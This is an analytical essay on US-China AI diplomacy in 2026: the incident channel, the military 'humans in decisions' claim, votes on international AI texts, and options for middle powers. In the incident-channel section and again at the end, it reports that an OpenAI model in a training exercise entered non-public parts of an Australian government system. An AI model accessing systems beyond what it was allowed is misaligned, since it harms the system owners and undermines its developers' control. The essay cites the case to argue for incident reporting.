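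When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The two countries' trade negotiators then took over most of the coordination, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. The trade teams meet often, so the AI talks have a fairly stable venue. But the arrangement ties AI safety to tariffs and chip controls, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well.

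Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side in the first round of talks. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

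Xi was in Washington by then, and the two governments published their results a day or two later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. Under both, the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese text. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

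Neither government called this a treaty, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Associated Press also saw no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, quoted in that story, thinks the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggests an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

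### Whether the November talks took place and the channel works

The November dialogue probably did not take place. On 17 November the two governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two sides should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the talks as set for November. Neither government seems to have reported a meeting by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or may have decided that the leaders' meeting on 19 November was enough.

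Reports conflict on whether the incident channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV News around the start of October that he understood it was already running. But on 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased Bessent as telling an American audience that the two countries were still establishing it. Bessent is probably the better source because he leads the talks for the United States. Perhaps officials could already call each other but had not settled the procedures. Nobody has reported that the channel has been used.

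EconoTimes points out that the public still doesn't know who staffs the channel, which incidents count or what the other side should do after a warning. A case from June 2026 shows why it matters which incidents count. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and it apologised in late September.

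If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, it would have looked to Beijing like American espionage. A prompt call from Washington might have prevented a dangerous reaction, but only if Beijing believed it. Because a government that was spying could make the same call as a cover story, the caller would need to provide evidence, such as the company's records of what the model did. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests in the same EconoTimes report that cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

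An honest warning would also embarrass the country that sent it and might reveal what its models can do, so the channel is much easier to set up than to use.

### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent made the most ambitious claim, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne carries the full Reuters story as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

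Bessent described the understanding in different ways in one interview. In the broadest version, humans take part in any military decision AI makes. In the others, AI may not act autonomously in "major military actions", or nobody may launch a major operation without a human being involved. The difference matters for systems such as a warship's automatic defences, which can fire at an incoming missile faster than an officer could react. If those defences used AI, the broadest version might forbid this, while the narrower ones almost certainly wouldn't.

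The Chinese accounts contain no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official English report, says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's statement rather than a joint agreement, and it doesn't mention the military. A longer Chinese version by Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It doesn't mention military decisions either. In both versions, the two sides agreed instead on a plan for carrying out their "constructive" relationship.

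| | Bessent, 20 November | Official Chinese reports, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who committed to it | Both leaders | Xi proposed it |
| What it covers | Military decisions, or major military actions | AI in general |
| What it requires | A human takes part | AI stays under human control |

This doesn't prove that Xi refused. Official summit reports are short and often omit things that both leaders said. But China published the nuclear promise in 2024, so the omission this time is informative. The Trump administration has also reported more agreement than China did about an earlier summit. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's text on the same summit kept using "AI". Xi probably said something in Shenzhen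 that Bessent could reasonably take as agreement, without China accepting a commitment that others could hold it to.

Even a clear written promise might not prevent much harm. In October CCTV News relayed a September CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer reread the intelligence report and discovered that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Humans made every decision, so if the officer hadn't looked again, the forces would have boarded an innocent ship without breaking any of Bessent's versions of the understanding. A more useful rule would require officers to know when AI has produced a report and to check its sources before using force.

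### Who refused to sign

At first, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills in July, both without a vote. Both resolutions were voluntary, and neither covered military uses.

Votes and signatures became more contested once governments turned to armies or institutions:

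| Text | Support | Refusals by democracies | Refusals by authoritarian governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Some attending states, but not the US | China |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 to 2 | None voted against | Russia, North Korea |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, Britain | None prominent |
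| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 to 6 | US, Israel | Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Burundi; China abstained |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries | US | China |
| UN vote on members of a scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2 | US, Paraguay | None voted against |

The United States refused four of these six texts and China refused two. All four American refusals came after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The country's political system stayed the same, so the change of government is a better explanation for the refusals. Russia, however, voted against both UN resolutions on weapons, as the sceptics would expect.

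The reasons also differed. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain objected that the Paris statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. At A Coruña, countries were asked to support principles such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and careful testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the countries' position to a prisoner's dilemma.

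The American refusals weaken the argument that authoritarian governments are the obstacle to global rules, because a leading democracy rejected several of these texts before anyone could find out whether China would obey them. Refusing to sign misleads nobody, just as leaving a treaty openly doesn't, so the refusals don't show that the United States is untrustworthy.

### Two positions on global governance

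The Trump administration has consistently opposed global governance of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, although the United States did endorse that summit's voluntary declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Trump himself opposed global AI rules at the UN in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The administration will make bilateral arrangements with China, but it doesn't want an international body to supervise American companies.

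China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its proposals since 2023 stress national sovereignty, every country's right to develop AI and opposition to technological barriers, by which it largely means American export controls. This position suits China because the UN can't impose rules on a permanent member of the Security Council, and because many poorer countries share China's complaints about access to chips and models.

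China's World AI Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 members. That month, China also formed partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at an AI conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). The organisation could spread Chinese technology, as critics fear, but it could also provide its members with training and models they couldn't otherwise afford. It is too new to have a record on safety, and it can't limit the United States, which has the best models but isn't a member.

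The UN's scientific panel is more widely accepted. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote, together with an annual dialogue on AI governance. Its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals. The panel assesses evidence but can't recommend binding rules. But the United States called it an overreach and voted against the list of members. The Security Council, which met on AI again in September 2026, can bind every state, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any resolution that would bind them.

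### Cheap promises or first steps

Strong evidence supports the reading that the rivals agree only to what requires no sacrifice from them. None of the five agreements requires either country to give up a model, a chip or a weapon. China signed at Bletchley but did not join the more specific statement by ministers in Seoul. Both countries refused the A Coruña principles, even though these weren't binding. The Commerce Department also announced its new restrictions on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so neither side had paused competition.

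People who favour the other reading think crisis channels and narrow promises have to come first, because officials learn who to call and what the other side means before they negotiate anything harder. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline memorandum in June 1963, weeks before they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. The AI agreements have also become somewhat more practical, from a general declaration in 2023 to a planned channel and a military memorandum in 2026.

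However, Beijing has tended to treat contact with the United States as a reward for good relations and to withdraw it when they turn bad, which is when a crisis channel is most useful. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024, China broke off talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

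The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise action. In the United States, CAISI can do some of this work, but trade officials run the talks. China's testing is spread over several bodies, and it isn't clear which of them would speak for the government.

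The first reading better describes the agreements made so far, while the second is mostly a forecast. Both could turn out to be right. A government that signs an agreement that demands little of it reveals little about whether it can be trusted, but it would reveal more by using the channel. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere government would report a serious accident 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent. After one honest report, the probability that the government is sincere rises from 50 to 80 percent. After a second, it rises to about 94 percent. Silence is harder to interpret, since there may have been no accident.

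The second reading would gain support if the two governments named the officials who run the channel, published a definition of an incident or signed the military memorandum. They could also put the Shenzhen understanding in writing when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Abiri suggests in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This seems promising because Bessent also wants pre-release checks on the agenda, and China already makes companies test chatbots before launch, though mainly for political content. A shared rule on testing for hacking and biological abilities would be the first agreement to require a noticeable sacrifice, because it would delay some releases.

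### What middle powers can do

Middle powers, such as Canada, South Korea, Britain and Brazil, can't build most frontier models, but they have written many of the texts on AI. Britain started the AI summits. The Netherlands and South Korea started the meetings on military AI and led the UN resolution on it. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the scientific panel, and Mexico led the resolution on nuclear command. This work gives other countries a common position, but a vote of 164 to 6 doesn't restrain the United States or Russia if both voted no.

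Other governments can still bind themselves. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña principles, although the United States and China did not. Ukraine's support is the most interesting because it is at war and relies heavily on drones, so it has more to lose from extra testing than a country at peace. If its army can follow the principles and still fight effectively, the claim that such rules only weaken the states that obey them will be less convincing.

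Middle powers also have customers and suppliers that American and Chinese companies need. A group of them could agree to buy models for hospitals and ministries only from developers that pass the same safety tests. The United States and China would not have to sign anything, and any company that wanted the business would have to comply, wherever it was based. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have even more leverage through chipmaking equipment and memory chips, but using it against the United States would be risky because all three depend on American military protection.

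The main difficulty for middle powers is acting together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to cooperate so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. Many would find this hard because the United States can offer each of them early access to models or chips, and China can offer cheap open-weight models and membership of its new organisation.

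Accidents give other countries a good reason to try to set their own reporting rules. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian system, but the planned incident channel connects only the United States and China. Australia and similar countries could require developers to notify them within a fixed time when a model enters their systems without permission, and could share those reports with one another. They would then learn of some accidents even if neither the United States nor China told them.
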